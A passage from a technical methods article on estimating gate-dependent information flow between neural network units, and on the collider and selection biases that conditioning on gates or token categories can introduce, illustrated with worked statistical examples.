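where A_i is a fixed negative number. No single parameter controls this path. Δ(t) and B(t) write the source into the state, and the model computes them from the same token as the source. Δ(t+1), C(t+1) and the output gate determine how much of it survives and comes out again. A short convolution over recent tokens comes before all this, so the source can have some effect on Δ(t+1) and C(t+1) as well. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes a similar local memory in the successor model Mamba-2.

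According to *TIDES* (2026), Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 also make these parameters depend on the input. *TIDES* proposes a variant in which Δ is the time elapsed between observations and the decay rate depends on the input instead. Splitting on Δ in that model would group steps by their spacing in time rather than by an input-dependent gate value.

### The candidates side by side

For recurrent networks, X and Y below are two units of the same layer. For the other architectures, X is part of a layer's input and Y is part of its output, and the text is fixed in advance.

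| Context variable | Is X(t) an input? | Is the target an input? | What it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM input gate at t+1 | Yes | Its past | New content entering the target cell |
| LSTM forget gate at t+1 | Yes | Its past | The target cell's own past |
| LSTM output gate at t+1 | Yes | Its past and, with peepholes, the cell value at t+1 | What the cell passes on |
| GRU update gate at t+1 | Yes | Its past | New content entering the target |
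| GRU reset gate at t+1 | Yes | Its past | The source's contribution to new content |
| Attention weight from t+1 to t | Yes, through the key | No | X(t)'s contribution in one head |
| Gate on attention values at t | Yes | No | What position t offers |
| Gate on attention output at t+1 | No, unless X is in a lower layer | No | Everything one head gathers |
| Additive-sink gate at t+1 | Yes, through the scores | No | Everything one head gathers |
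| Feed-forward gate at t+1 | Yes, through attention | No | One feed-forward unit |
| Expert router at t+1 | Yes, through attention | No | Which experts run |
| State-space Δ and B at t | Yes | No | Writing X(t) into the state |
| State-space Δ and C at t+1 | Only through the convolution | No | Keeping and reading the state |
| Token category | No | No | Nothing directly |

A "no" in both middle columns does not make a variable safe, because it may still share inputs with the source and the target.

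### Controlling a link and accompanying it

Some variables separate strong from weak influence without affecting the link itself. Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, with climate science in mind. Soil moisture, for example, changes how other variables interact and itself depends on rainfall. They contrast two systems with an on/off context R. In the first, Y = R·g(T) + noise, so R switches the link from T to Y on and off. In the second, Y = max(T, T₀) + noise. R does not appear in this equation, but T seldom exceeds the threshold T₀ when R is 0, so T seldom affects Y then.

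The data for R = 0 look alike in both systems because T doesn't predict Y in either. Intervening to raise T would change Y in the second system but not in the first. The second system's link is missing from the R = 0 data only because T never takes the values there at which it affects Y. Günther and colleagues call this the support problem.

Neural networks can easily produce the second case, since many units output 0 for all negative inputs. If the source stays low throughout ordinary prose, it may never push the target above 0, and the estimate for prose will be 0 even though the wiring is the same as for code. Comparing the range of X between strata would reveal this. A climate scientist must assume that the chosen indicator takes part in the mechanism, but a network analyst can check this in the network's equations. The proofs that Günther and colleagues give are harder to apply to networks,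 since they cover data without a time dimension and assume that there are no hidden common causes.

### Gates or token categories

If the analyst supplies the text, no activation can change a token's category, which is the main advantage of categories over gates. This advantage disappears when the model writes the text, because X(t) then affects the choice of token t+1 and so that token's category. Feeding the finished text back into the model doesn't restore the advantage, because activations have already shaped that text.

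Even for supplied text, a part-of-speech label can depend on later words that the network has not yet processed, because taggers normally use the whole sentence. A category that depends on several tokens can also make those tokens dependent on one another within a stratum. A label is easier to interpret if it depends only on token t+1, or only on tokens up to t+1.

The larger weakness of a category is that it may match the gate poorly. In the invented example from the previous section, the target copies a fair bit on half of the steps, when the gate is open, and is random on the rest. If a token category agrees with the gate 80% of the time, the transfer entropy is 0.531 bits in the "open" category and 0.029 bits in the "closed" one, compared with 1 and 0 bits for the gate itself. The average of 0.280 bits is closer to the pooled value of 0.189 than to the 0.5 bits from conditioning on the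 gate.

Baan and colleagues tested how closely gates follow a category in GRU networks trained to apply two lookup tables in succession to a string of three bits. All the networks had the same architecture, but half also received guidance on where to attend during training. The team then trained linear classifiers to predict which of eight tables a network was applying, using the gates of its decoder (the part that produces the output). The classifiers were 100% accurate for the guided networks. For the others, they were only about 53% accurate with the update gates and 52% with the reset gates, compared with 12.5% for always guessing the most common table.

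The same category was therefore a much better guide to the gates in one set of networks than in the other, though both had the same task and design. Even the perfect result is for the gates taken together. Reaching 95% of the full accuracy took about 22 update-gate units on average, so any single gate may not follow the table closely. For a particular link, the analyst should check how much of the variation in the relevant gate the category explains.

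The choice also depends on the claim. To test whether a link is stronger in computer code than in prose, a researcher should condition on which of the two a token comes from, even if no gate tracks that distinction. Anyone claiming that a gate switches the link has to condition on the gate and account for its endogeneity.

### How finely to divide

Finer strata are more uniform, but they also remove variation that the estimate needs. Suppose that X(t) is the sum of three independent properties of token t, each Gaussian with variance 1, and that Y(t+1) equals X(t) plus an unrelated property of token t+1, also with variance 1. The tokens are independent of one another. The slope from X to Y is 1 whatever the context, but the transfer entropy shrinks as the categories become finer:

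| Properties of token t held fixed | Variance left in X | Transfer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.00 |
| One | 2 | 0.79 |
| Two | 1 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

In a deeper layer, X would also depend on earlier tokens, so fixing the current token would still leave variation in X to measure. Conditioning on the whole text up to position t would remove that variation, because it makes every activation up to that position constant.

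Conditioning on every gate in a layer can also fix the source exactly, even without conditioning on the text. The networks of Baan and colleagues have 512 state units, and therefore 512 update gates and 512 reset gates. In the encoder, which reads the input, these 1,024 gate values depend on the 512 previous states and a 16-number representation of the new token. Inverting the sigmoids gives 1,024 linear equations in 528 unknowns, which normally have only one solution. In practice, the strata become too small for estimation long before every gate is included.

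For a single link, the equations can be used to limit the conditioning to gates on its path, such as r_j and z_k for a GRU. Splitting each of these two gates into low and high gives four strata. Each additional gate doubles that number and may be unrelated to the link. If a finer category leaves the slope unchanged and only lowers the transfer entropy, as in the example above, the coarser category is enough.

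### Thresholds for continuous gates

A continuous gate has no natural strata. Baan and colleagues count a gate as closed below 0.1 and open above 0.9, a convention from earlier work on recurrent networks, and leave the steps in between out of both groups. By this standard, the update gates in both the encoder and the decoder of their unguided networks were mostly closed, so a stratum of open steps could be nearly empty. In the decoders of the guided networks, some update gates were often open.

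The same cut-offs would work poorly for gated attention. The sigmoid gates on attention output that Qiu and colleagues trained had a mean of 0.116 with one gate per element and 0.172 with one gate per head. Gate values cannot be negative, so a mean of 0.116 implies that at most 13% of them exceed 0.9. Most were below 0.5. A low value also doesn't prove that a path is closed, since larger weights after the gate can compensate. It is safer to compare a gate's values with that gate's own distribution.

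In their simulations, Günther and colleagues split a continuous variable at its quantiles, which lets the analyst choose the size of each stratum. But if a gate is nearly always close to 0, a split at the median would compare closed steps with slightly less closed ones. Comparing the top tenth with the bottom half might be more informative. Analysts should report the average gate value in each stratum with the estimates, so readers can see how large the contrast was.

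A gate that hardly varies cannot serve as a context variable. If it is always open, the pooled estimate already describes the open state. If it is open on one step in a thousand, those steps may all come from one unusual document. One variant that Qiu and colleagues tested has learned gate values that do not depend on the input, so its gates can't define strata.

There is a way to check whether the bins are too wide. Günther and colleagues distinguish a link that a threshold switches on from one whose strength also changes continuously with the variable W behind the threshold. They give the example

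Y = (α + 1[C])·(1 + βW)·X + noise

where C is on or off according to W, and 1[C] is 1 when C is on. If α is 0, the link vanishes when C is off. If β is not 0, W still affects the strength of the link within a stratum. Gates multiply their signals, so they generally behave in the second way, and any threshold is an approximation. The analyst can repeat the interaction test within each stratum. If the product of gate and source still improves predictions, the stratum mixes noticeably different strengths and may need dividing. Günther and colleagues only sketch their treatment of thresholded variables as a possible extension, so this check has a sound rationale but no record of performance.

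The analyst should choose gates and cut-offs on one set of documents and estimate influence on another. Someone who tests 20 gates, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one spurious difference if the tests are independent. Trying many cut-offs on one gate also raises this risk, but by less because the tests overlap. The analyst should split the data by document, not by token, because neighbouring tokens are too similar to provide a fresh test.

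### Inferring contexts from the data

When no recorded variable seems to define the contexts, or there are too many gates to try, several methods can infer the contexts from the time series themselves. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts* (Rabel and Runge, 2026) reviews the main ones. The simplest cuts the series into windows and estimates a causal graph in each. Another first looks for change points, then estimates a graph for each segment between them. A third clusters either the data or the resulting graphs. More elaborate methods fit several models at once and assign each time step to the model that predicts it best.

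All of these methods need some assumption about how contexts are arranged. Suppose X(t) and Y(t+1) are independent fair bits, and a method can assign each time step to either the model "Y copies X" or the model "Y inverts X". Every step fits one of the two models perfectly, so the method finds one bit of transfer in each context even though X and Y are unrelated. Requiring each context to last for many consecutive steps prevents this, because a chance match to either model rarely lasts that long.

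Rabel and Runge have two further objections. First, most of these methods assign a single context to the whole system, although links may change independently. Ten links that switch on and off separately produce up to 1,024 overall contexts. Second, the methods usually assign contexts before estimating the graphs. Some steps always end up in the wrong context, and as the data grow, the independence tests become sensitive enough to detect false links caused by these errors. In Rabel and Runge's simulations, this made results substantially worse on large data sets.

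Rabel and Runge's own framework tests one link at a time and leaves recovering the contexts until later. Ordinary causal discovery methods test whether two variables are independent, given some others. Rabel and Runge replace this test with one that has three possible outcomes: independent throughout the data, dependent throughout, or independent in some parts and dependent in others. Existing discovery algorithms can use the results with little change. A further step works out which combinations of changing links occur together, and the final output is one graph with the changing links marked. In an illustration on a 100 by 100 grid, one link exists only in the southern half and another only in the eastern half, and the method is not given either boundary in advance.

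The analyst must still specify the kind of pattern the framework should look for, such as long stretches of time or connected regions of space. Rabel and Runge prove that no method can detect every possible departure from uniform data. Their analysis excludes causal cycles within a time step, and their experiments use continuous variables, linear relations and mostly systems without hidden common causes. Activations in a language model are strongly nonlinear and have the text as a common driver, so the reported performance may not transfer to them.

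The assumption of persistence fits a passage of code or a list, which may continue for hundreds of tokens, much better than it fits a gate, which can open for one token and close at the next. One could look for a link that depends on a gate by sorting the time steps by the gate's value and searching for a change along that order instead of along the text. The framework allows patterns in parameters other than time, so this could locate a threshold without fixing it beforehand, but the gate would still be endogenous.

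## When conditioning on a gate creates false influence

Most gates take the source, the target or both as inputs. Conditioning on such a gate can distort an estimate, depending on the gate's other inputs and on whether the network computes the gate before or after the target's next value. A link is considered false here if the estimate is above 0 but overwriting X(t) would not change Y(t+1).

Small diagrams help locate false links. An arrow A → B means that the network computes B partly from A. In a chain, A → B → C, or a common cause, A ← B → C, the variables A and C are dependent, and conditioning on B removes the dependence. In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are independent, but conditioning on B makes them dependent.

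*Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) applies these rules to time series. A Granger test on only the two end series finds a link in a chain and, correctly, none in a collider. Adding the middle series removes the indirect link in the chain but creates a false one in the collider. Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, discuss this error in the social sciences and warn that it can be hard to recognise. The error should be easier to recognise in a neural network, because the code specifies every arrow in the causal graph.

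The numerical examples below are invented, and their values come from direct calculation, not from measurements on a network.

### A gate computed from the source and the target's present value

The simplest diagram is X(t) → G ← Y(t), where X(t), Y(t) and G may each also affect Y(t+1). The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways of dividing the information that X(t) and G together provide about Y(t+1), given Y(t):

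I(Y(t+1); X(t), G | Y(t)) = I(Y(t+1); X(t) | Y(t)) + I(Y(t+1); G | X(t), Y(t))

I(Y(t+1); X(t), G | Y(t)) = I(Y(t+1); G | Y(t)) + I(Y(t+1); X(t) | Y(t), G)

X(t) and Y(t) determine G completely, so the last term of the first line is 0. Equating the two lines gives

T(X→Y) = I(Y(t+1); G | Y(t)) + I(Y(t+1); X(t) | Y(t), G)

The final term is the conditional transfer entropy. Since neither term can be negative, conditioning on G can lower the average transfer entropy but cannot raise it. If the pooled transfer entropy is 0, it is also 0 in every stratum, so this kind of gate cannot create a false link. The transfer entropy in a single stratum can still exceed the pooled value. For example, a target might copy X when its own present state is 1 and take a random value when it is 0. If G equals that state, the transfer entropy is 1 bit when G is 1 and 0 bits when G is 0, while the pooled value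 is 0.5 bits.

Conditioning on a gate can hide a real link. Suppose G = σ(aX(t) + bY(t)), with a ≠ 0. Because the sigmoid is invertible, G and Y(t) together determine X(t) exactly. Conditioning on both leaves no uncertainty about X(t), so the conditional transfer entropy is 0 however strongly X drives the target.

Conditioning on coarse strata of the gate removes less of the measured influence than conditioning on fine ones. Let Y(t+1) = X(t) + noise, where X and the noise are standard normal, and suppose we split the time steps at the median of a gate that rises with X. The variance of X within each half is 0.363 instead of 1, and the Granger causality F falls from 0.693 to 0.310. The slope of Y(t+1) on X(t) is still 1 in both halves, so reporting the slopes would show that the link has not weakened.

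Conditioning on a gate can also hide a real link that runs through the gate. Suppose X and the target's present state are independent fair bits, and the target keeps its state when the gate is 1 and is set by a coin toss when the gate is 0. If the gate equals X, the transfer entropy from X to the target is 0.311 bits, and conditioning on the gate reduces it to 0. James and colleagues describe the same pattern in a chain X → Z → Y, where conditioning on Z correctly removes an indirect link. Whether 0 is the right answer depends on the question, because changing X would change the target, but only through the gate.

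A gate G can carry information about the source X without being on the path from X to the target Y, so the term I(Y(t+1); G | Y(t)) does not measure the share of influence that passes through the gate. If Y copies X directly, and G equals X but scales nothing, the term is the full 1 bit even though no influence passes through G.

The guarantee against false links applies to transfer entropy but not to linear Granger causality. For example, in a single transition where X(t) and Y(t) are independent standard normals and Y(t+1) = Y(t)², X has a coefficient of 0 over all steps. In the half of steps where X(t) + Y(t) > 0, X and Y are negatively correlated, and including X improves the linear fit to Y(t)². Its coefficient becomes 0.21 and F is about 0.026. This happens because the restricted regression conditions only on a linear function of the target's past, which does not block the path through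 the collider.

### A gate with a hidden input

An actual gate seldom depends only on X(t) and Y(t). Let U be another of its inputs, one that the analyst has not recorded and that also affects the target:

X(t) → G ← U → Y(t+1)

Let X and U be independent fair bits, drawn afresh at every step, with Y(t+1) = U(t) and G(t) = X(t) XOR U(t). Y's past contains only earlier values of U, so it provides no information about the current one. X has no effect on Y, and the pooled transfer entropy from X to Y is 0. But G and X together determine U, and therefore Y(t+1), so the conditional transfer entropy is 1 bit for each value of G. Conditioning on U as well returns it to 0.

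These are the same values as for the context that reverses a real link. The two systems have the same joint distribution over X, Y and G, so no amount of data on those variables would distinguish them. Flipping X would flip the target only in the system with the real link. *Re-examining Granger Causality* proposes accepting a link only if both the two-series estimate and the conditioned one find it. That rule would reject both the false link here and the real one.

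In an LSTM, U can be part of the target unit's own past. If the analyst records only the unit's output, the memory cell can hold content that barely appears in the record while the output gate is nearly closed. Gates with peephole connections take this content as input, and it can also affect the next output.

The incoming token is an even more common hidden input. In both LSTMs and GRUs, token t+1 affects the gate and the new content that the gate admits:

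X(t) → gate ← token t+1 → new content → Y(t+1)

The other units in the layer have the same two routes. This structure is therefore the normal state of affairs in a recurrent network.

An extra input creates false influence if it also reaches the target by a route that avoids the gate and the analyst has not conditioned on anything along that route. If the input reaches the target only through the gate, conditioning on the exact gate value blocks that route, and the link that remains is real.

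A gate that adds its inputs gives a smaller error than XOR, which is an extreme case. Let X and U be independent standard normals, let the gate be open when X + U > 0, and let Y(t+1) = U + noise, where the noise has variance 1. F is then 0.093 both when the gate is open and when it is closed, but 0 when the data are pooled.

Conditioning on a gate creates a weaker dependence between any two of its inputs when the gate has more inputs. If a gate sums n independent standard normal inputs with equal weights, and the analyst splits the steps at the gate's median, two inputs have a correlation of −0.637/(n − 0.637) within each half. That is −0.467 for two inputs, −0.068 for ten and about −0.001 for 512. But these small dependences can add up in a target that depends on the same inputs as the gate. With ten inputs, if the target is the sum of the nine other than X, its correlation with X is −0.30.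 Language-model corpora are also large enough to make small errors statistically significant. With a million independent steps, even a correlation of −0.068 is about 68 standard errors from 0.

### A gate computed from the target's next value

The gate can also come after the target in the order of computation:

X(t) → G ← Y(t+1)

Suppose X(t) and Y(t+1) are independent fair bits, and the gate G is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. When G is 1, neither bit varies, so the transfer entropy is 0. When G is 0, the three remaining combinations are equally likely, and Y(t+1) must be 0 if X(t) is 1. The transfer entropy is then 0.252 bits. G is 0 in three quarters of the steps, so the conditional average is 0.189 bits.

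A real link can produce the same pooled transfer entropy of 0.189 bits, for example when the target copies X whenever an independent gate is open and the gate is open half of the time. In the systems below, the target's own past is uninformative.

| System | Does X affect Y? | Pooled (bits) | Conditional on G (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X when an independent gate is open | Yes | 0.189 | 0.5 |
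| Y is X XOR an independent gate | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Y copies a hidden input U, and G is X XOR U | No | 0 | 1 |
| G is X AND the next value of Y | No | 0 | 0.189 |
| Y copies X, and G also copies X | Yes | 1 | 0 |

Continuous variables behave similarly. If X(t) and Y(t+1) are independent standard normals and the analyst splits the steps by the sign of X(t) + Y(t+1), their correlation is −0.467 in each half and F is 0.246. Among steps with a high sum, a low X must come with a high Y, and the same trade-off holds when the sum is low.

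In Günther and colleagues' soil-moisture example, moisture depends on both rain and latent heat flux, the heat that leaves the ground with evaporating water. Analysing only dry periods would therefore produce a false correlation between rain and heat flux. In their simulations, they thresholded one of eight variables to define the contexts, then compared a standard discovery algorithm run separately on each context with a version designed to avoid selection bias. The separate runs usually reported more false links, but in systems with causal cycles they reported fewer at the largest sample size of 3,000.

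Günther and colleagues also show that a context variable alters real links into the variables it affects, while conditioning on it creates false links, through selection bias, among the variables that affect it. If the system has no causal cycles, the same pair of variables cannot show both effects. They also assume there are no hidden inputs. With a hidden input U, a gate can both alter a real link from X to Y and add a false one between the same two units.

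### Which stratum the false link appears in

The AND gate's closed stratum has a false link and its open one does not. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, explain this kind of asymmetry for epidemiological studies, where S = 1 means that a person enters the sample. They model the chance of selection as

P(S = 1 | X, Y) = exp(δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY)

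If the interaction δ₃ is 0, the chance of selection is a factor that depends on X multiplied by a factor that depends on Y. Selection can then remove most of the data without biasing the slope between X and Y. Otherwise, in a linear regression whose residuals are normal with variance σ², the slope among the selected data is the true slope plus δ₃σ².

A softer AND gate opens with a probability equal to the product of two factors, one for X and one for Y(t+1). Each factor is 0.8 if its bit is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. X and Y(t+1) remain independent among the open steps, but among the closed steps their odds ratio is 0.49, where 1 would mean independence. An analyst would find a link when the gate is closed and none when it is open, the reverse of what a working gate produces.

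A threshold on a sum does not split into factors, so it biases both halves. Gkatzionis and colleagues also tried selection rules that do not fit their equation, including one that selects both extremes of a hidden score. When X was binary, the bias still grew in proportion to the fitted δ₃. They found this numerically, without proving it, and did not study time series. For gates, the result suggests that the bias depends on how the source and target combine in the gate, as well as on whether both feed it.

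A further safeguard is to condition only on variables no later than the target. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (2020) proves that if some set of measured variables makes two variables in a time series independent, then a set that includes nothing after the later of the two will too. Removing a false link from X(t) to Y(t+1) therefore never requires conditioning on anything after t+1. Token position alone is too coarse to apply this rule in a transformer, because a gate in layer 6 and a target in layer 5 may both be labelled t+1 even though the network computes the gate after the target.

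### Attention weights before and after the layer

An attention weight depends on the later token through its query, as *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) notes, and on the earlier one through its key. Leaving out positional encoding, the score behind the weight from position t+1 to position t is a sum of products:

score(t+1, t) = Σ_i Σ_j x_i(t+1)·B_ij·x_j(t)

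Here x is the state that enters the attention layer, and the matrix B comes from the learned query and key matrices. If X is unit j and Y is unit i, the score contains the term B_ij·Y(t+1)·X(t).

Suppose that the analyst reads the target before attention, as part of the state that enters the layer. The diagram is then

X(t) → key → attention weight ← query ← Y(t+1)

When the text is fixed in advance, X(t) cannot affect Y(t+1) because this layer's attention has not yet acted. The attention weight still depends on both units.

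The error can be larger than for a gate that adds its inputs. Let X(t) and Y(t+1) be independent standard normals and let the score be their product, with the rest of the attention pattern held fixed. The attention weight is above its median exactly when X(t) and Y(t+1) have the same sign. Their correlation is 0.637 at high attention and −0.637 at low attention, and F is 0.520 in both strata but 0 when they are pooled. An interaction test would find that the slope of X depends strongly on attention, even though X has no effect on Y.

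In an actual head, the product of two particular units is one of very many terms in the score. If that product accounts for 1% of the score's variance and the rest is independent normal noise, the correlation within each stratum shrinks to about 0.08 in magnitude. The error will be largest for pairs of units that the head compares, which may well be the pairs an analyst wants to study.

Reading the target after attention changes the diagram. Let U be the state at position t+1 before the layer. It helps to set the weight through the query, and it also reaches the layer's output through the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output:

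X(t) → attention weight ← U → Y(t+1)

X(t) now also has a real effect on the target, because the head moves content from position t to position t+1, so the estimate mixes the real link with the false one. Suppose the target is U + 0.5·X(t) and the score is U·X(t), where U and X(t) are both standard normal. The real slope is 0.5 at every attention weight, but the fitted slope is 1.14 at high attention and −0.14 at low attention, which makes a constant link look like one that attention switches on.

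If the target is read after attention, an analyst can add U to the predictors, because U exists before the target's value does. In this example, adding U returns the slope to 0.5 in both strata. This correction isn't possible for a target read before attention, because the variable that makes the weight a collider is the target itself, and a regression can't include its own outcome as a predictor.

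Gates on attention output avoid this collider because the network computes them only from the state at position t+1. If X(t) neither affects that state nor shares causes with it, splitting on the gate leaves X unrelated to the target. The split can still distort a real link. Suppose X is in a lower layer, Y(t+1) = X(t) + noise with both terms standard normal, and the gate is open when Y(t+1) is positive. The slope of Y(t+1) on X(t) is 1 over all steps but 0.53 over the open steps.

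### Categories of generated tokens

When the model generates the text itself, activations at position t help determine token t+1 and therefore that token's category. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) represents generation as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable is a function of its causes and independent noise. In the version that *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) summarises, the sampler adds random noise to the model's score for each word in the vocabulary and picks the word with the highest total.

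Let Z be a second unit at position t, one that also influences the choice of token and that later positions can read through attention. Two paths pass through the token:

X(t) → token t+1 → Y(t+1)

X(t) → token t+1 ← Z(t) → Y(t+1)

The first path is a real effect of X, and conditioning on the token's category removes part of it. The second path carries no influence until the analyst conditions on the category. *When less conditioning provides better estimates* finds both errors in research on social mobility. A mother's education may affect whom she has children with, and therefore the father's education, which affects the child's. Controlling for the father's education removes this part of the mother's effect. It also links her education to any unmeasured traits of the father that affect both his education and the child's.

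Noise in the sampler weakens the false link. Suppose the token is a digit when X + Z + noise > 0, where X and Z are independent standard normals, and the target Y is Z plus separate noise of variance 1. Within each category, F from X to Y is 0.093 if the sampler adds no noise and 0.03 if its noise has variance 1. The same two units could therefore appear more strongly linked at a low sampling temperature, where the choice of token is less random.

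Conditioning on the category of token t instead of token t+1 avoids the direct collider, since token t exists before the network computes X(t). But earlier activations helped choose token t, so a weaker false link can remain if they also affect X(t) and Y(t+1).

Conditioning on a broader outcome, such as whether the model solved a problem or refused to answer, causes the same error. These outcomes are effects of many activations, and so descendants of many colliders. Conditioning on a descendant usually creates less false influence than conditioning on the collider itself. In the example with the hidden bit, conditioning on a variable that agrees with G on 80% of steps gives 0.278 bits of false transfer entropy instead of 1 bit.

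### Categories defined by several tokens

Even with supplied text, a category can be a collider if its definition involves more than one position:

X(t) ← token t → category ← token t+1 → Y(t+1)

Labels such as "repeats the previous token's class" have this form. Suppose each token is independently a noun or a verb with equal probability, and X and Y both encode the current token's class. Over all steps, the class at t provides no information about the class at t+1. But the two classes always match at steps labeled as repeats and always differ at the others, so each stratum has 1 bit of transfer entropy.

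The factor rule for selection also applies to tokens. The category "tokens t and t+1 are both digits" imposes a separate condition on each position, so independent tokens remain independent within it. Outside the category, they become dependent. When half of all tokens are digits, this is the same as the AND gate case, and the false influence averages 0.189 bits over all steps. When 10% are digits, the average is 0.013 bits. The category "at least one of the two is a digit" instead creates a false link inside the category and none outside it.

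*Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) warns that selection, rather than direct causation, can make elements of a sequence dependent, and that a model which treats this dependence as causal could be badly biased. Its example is a data set that keeps only days on which two variables both exceed a threshold. If the variables were originally independent, they would still be independent on the days kept, and the false link would be among the days discarded. Selecting days by the variables' total, or by overall market activity, would create a false link among the days kept.

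Even a pooled estimate may be conditional in this sense, because someone chose the corpus. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a data set in which two independent properties of the world both affect whether a text is included. The properties are dependent among the included texts, and a model trained on those texts can learn the dependence as if it held generally. Separately, if the analyst filters their own corpus for documents with a lot of code or a lot of mathematics, the two become negatively related across that corpus, so units that respond to them will appear related too.

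### Why the target's past does not always block the path

Transfer entropy conditions on the target's past, which is sometimes enough to keep a gate computed from earlier activations from creating false influence. It is enough when the gate depends only on X(t) and the recorded Y(t), as the chain rule showed. It can also be enough when there is a hidden input U. If U affects the target only through a recorded Y(t), conditioning on the full value of Y(t) blocks the route from U.

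The objection fails if U has any other route to the target. In the XOR example, the target's entire recorded past contains no information about the current U. The objection fails more clearly when the gate is computed from Y(t+1), because the false path includes only X(t), the gate and Y(t+1), not the past.

Recording the pasts of more series is not a complete answer either. Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, define Granger noncausality relative to a chosen set of series, so adding or removing a series can change the result. One of their examples has three recorded series and a hidden one, Z. The first two equations are

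X₁(t) = α₁Z(t−2) + β₁₂X₂(t−1) + ε₁(t)

X₂(t) = α₂Z(t−1) + β₂₃X₃(t−1) + ε₂(t)

A third equation makes X₃ depend on the past of X₂. X₃ does not appear in the equation for X₁, so it can affect X₁ only through X₂. In terms of gates, X₃ is the source, X₂ the gate and X₁ the target. Conditioning on X₂ should remove the whole link, but X₂ is also a collider of X₃ and Z:

X₃(t−2) → X₂(t−1) ← Z(t−2) → X₁(t)

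Suppose α₁ = α₂ = 1, β₂₃ = 0.5, and Z and the noise terms all have equal variances. In a regression of X₁ on the full past of all three recorded series, including X₁ itself, X₃ has a coefficient of −0.25 at a lag of two steps.

Eichler and Didelez also draw a graph in which a variable c passes a's effect on to b and shares a hidden cause with b. Conditioning on c blocks the indirect path but opens the path through the hidden cause, so no set of recorded variables makes a and b independent.

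The target's past can even be the collider. Suppose that each token has two independent properties, A and H, both standard normal and drawn afresh at every position. X records A for the current token. Y adds up A and H for the current token and H for the previous one:

X(t) = A(t)

Y(t) = A(t) + H(t) + H(t−1)

X(t) neither affects Y(t+1) nor correlates with it. But Y(t) mixes A(t), which is irrelevant to the next value, with H(t), which is part of it. Once the regression includes Y(t), knowing X(t) helps to separate the two:

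X(t) ← A(t) → Y(t) ← H(t) → Y(t+1)

Without a gate or strata, a regression on one lag of each unit gives X a coefficient of −0.5, and F is 0.065. Longer histories make the error worse because they let the regression reconstruct H more accurately. As the number of lags grows, F approaches 0.269.

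## Estimating influence within one context

An estimate for one context uses the same regressions or entropies as a pooled estimate, but assembling the samples is harder and there are fewer of them. The order below follows from the definitions and from practice in other fields.

1. Fix the units, their layers and the number of lags.
2. Run the network on the documents and record the activations and the context variable at every position.
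3. Build one row per time step from the complete sequence. It holds Y(t+1), Y(t), X(t), any earlier lags, the context at t and at t+1, and the document's label.
4. Keep the rows that belong to the stratum.
5. Estimate the influence.
6. Test the estimate against surrogates, which are altered copies of the data in which X cannot help to predict Y.
7. Repeat on new documents without changing any of these choices.

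### Why the rows come before the selection

If a stratum contains positions 10, 11, 40 and 41 of a document and the analyst joins them into one series, position 40 directly follows position 11, and that one-step lag spans 29 tokens. When a gate opens on a random 5% of tokens, 95% of adjacent pairs in the joined series were not adjacent in the text. For passages of code that average 20 tokens, about 5% of pairs were not adjacent in the text.

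Joining mostly hides influence. If Y(t+1) = X(t) + noise, with both terms standard normal and drawn fresh at every step, F is 0.693 on correctly built rows but about 0.001 in the joined series for the random gate. Joining can also make influence appear at the wrong lag. If the target copies a random bit that the source held two tokens earlier, the transfer entropy at a lag of one is 0, but joining every second token raises it to 1 bit.

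Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) provide some evidence of how joining affects language-model activations. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* studies auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. When a model read sentences from different documents joined together, a feature's signal faded faster than in natural documents. Past features helped to reconstruct later activations only when they came from the true preceding text. Joining recorded activations differs more from natural text, because the network never processed the two sides of the join next to each other.

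Selecting complete rows avoids the problem because Y(t) and X(t) keep their true values even if position t lies outside the stratum. The only rows that need to be discarded because of their lags are those at the start of a document, where the lags would come from the previous document.

### Context at t, at t+1 or at both

Selecting samples by C(t) gives the influence of source values that occur in the context, even if the context changes at t+1. To estimate the influence on target values that occur in the context, regardless of the context at t, samples are selected by C(t+1) instead. Requiring both conditions excludes transitions between contexts.

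The relevant value of a gate is its value when it multiplies the signal. Suppose the invented gate that opens and closes acts at t+1. Splitting by its value at t+1 gives the usual 1 bit when it is open and 0 bits when it is closed, but splitting by its value at t gives the pooled 0.189 bits in both strata.

For a token category, whether to select on position t alone or on t+1 as well depends on the claim. Requiring both can greatly reduce the sample. If a category covers a random 5% of 100,000 positions, only about 250 rows have both t and t+1 inside it, compared with about 4,750 if the category comes in passages of 20 tokens. Selecting at t+1 also conditions on the incoming token, which can raise transfer entropy by removing uncertainty about the target. If the model wrote the text, this can also open a collider path.

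### Regressions by stratum and with an interaction

The simplest estimator fits the restricted and full regressions separately in each stratum, each with its own intercept. It needs little data. With 5,000 independent rows and one source lag, an F above about 0.0008 is significant at the 5% level. The estimator misses any dependence that isn't linear within the stratum.

The interaction test described earlier uses every row instead. Written out for a gate G, the regression is

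Y(t+1) = a₀ + a₁·Y(t) + b·X(t) + c·G + d·G·X(t) + h·G·Y(t) + e(t+1)

G is the gate value at the time the analyst chooses. The slope of X is b + d·G, so d is the coefficient to test for gating. A separate test of whether b + d·g is 0 checks whether X has any influence at a particular gate value g.

The term h·G·Y(t) is easy to leave out, but without it the regression can show an influence of X on Y that does not exist. Suppose a gate G, equally likely to be 0 or 1, scales only the target's own past, as a forget gate does, so that Y(t+1) = G·Y(t) + noise. Suppose also that X(t) has no effect on Y(t+1) but has a correlation of 0.6 with Y(t), and that both X(t) and Y(t) are standard normal and independent of G. Without the term, the regression gives d = 0.6, with a slope for X of −0.3 when the gate is closed and 0.3 when it is open. With the term included, both slopes are 0.

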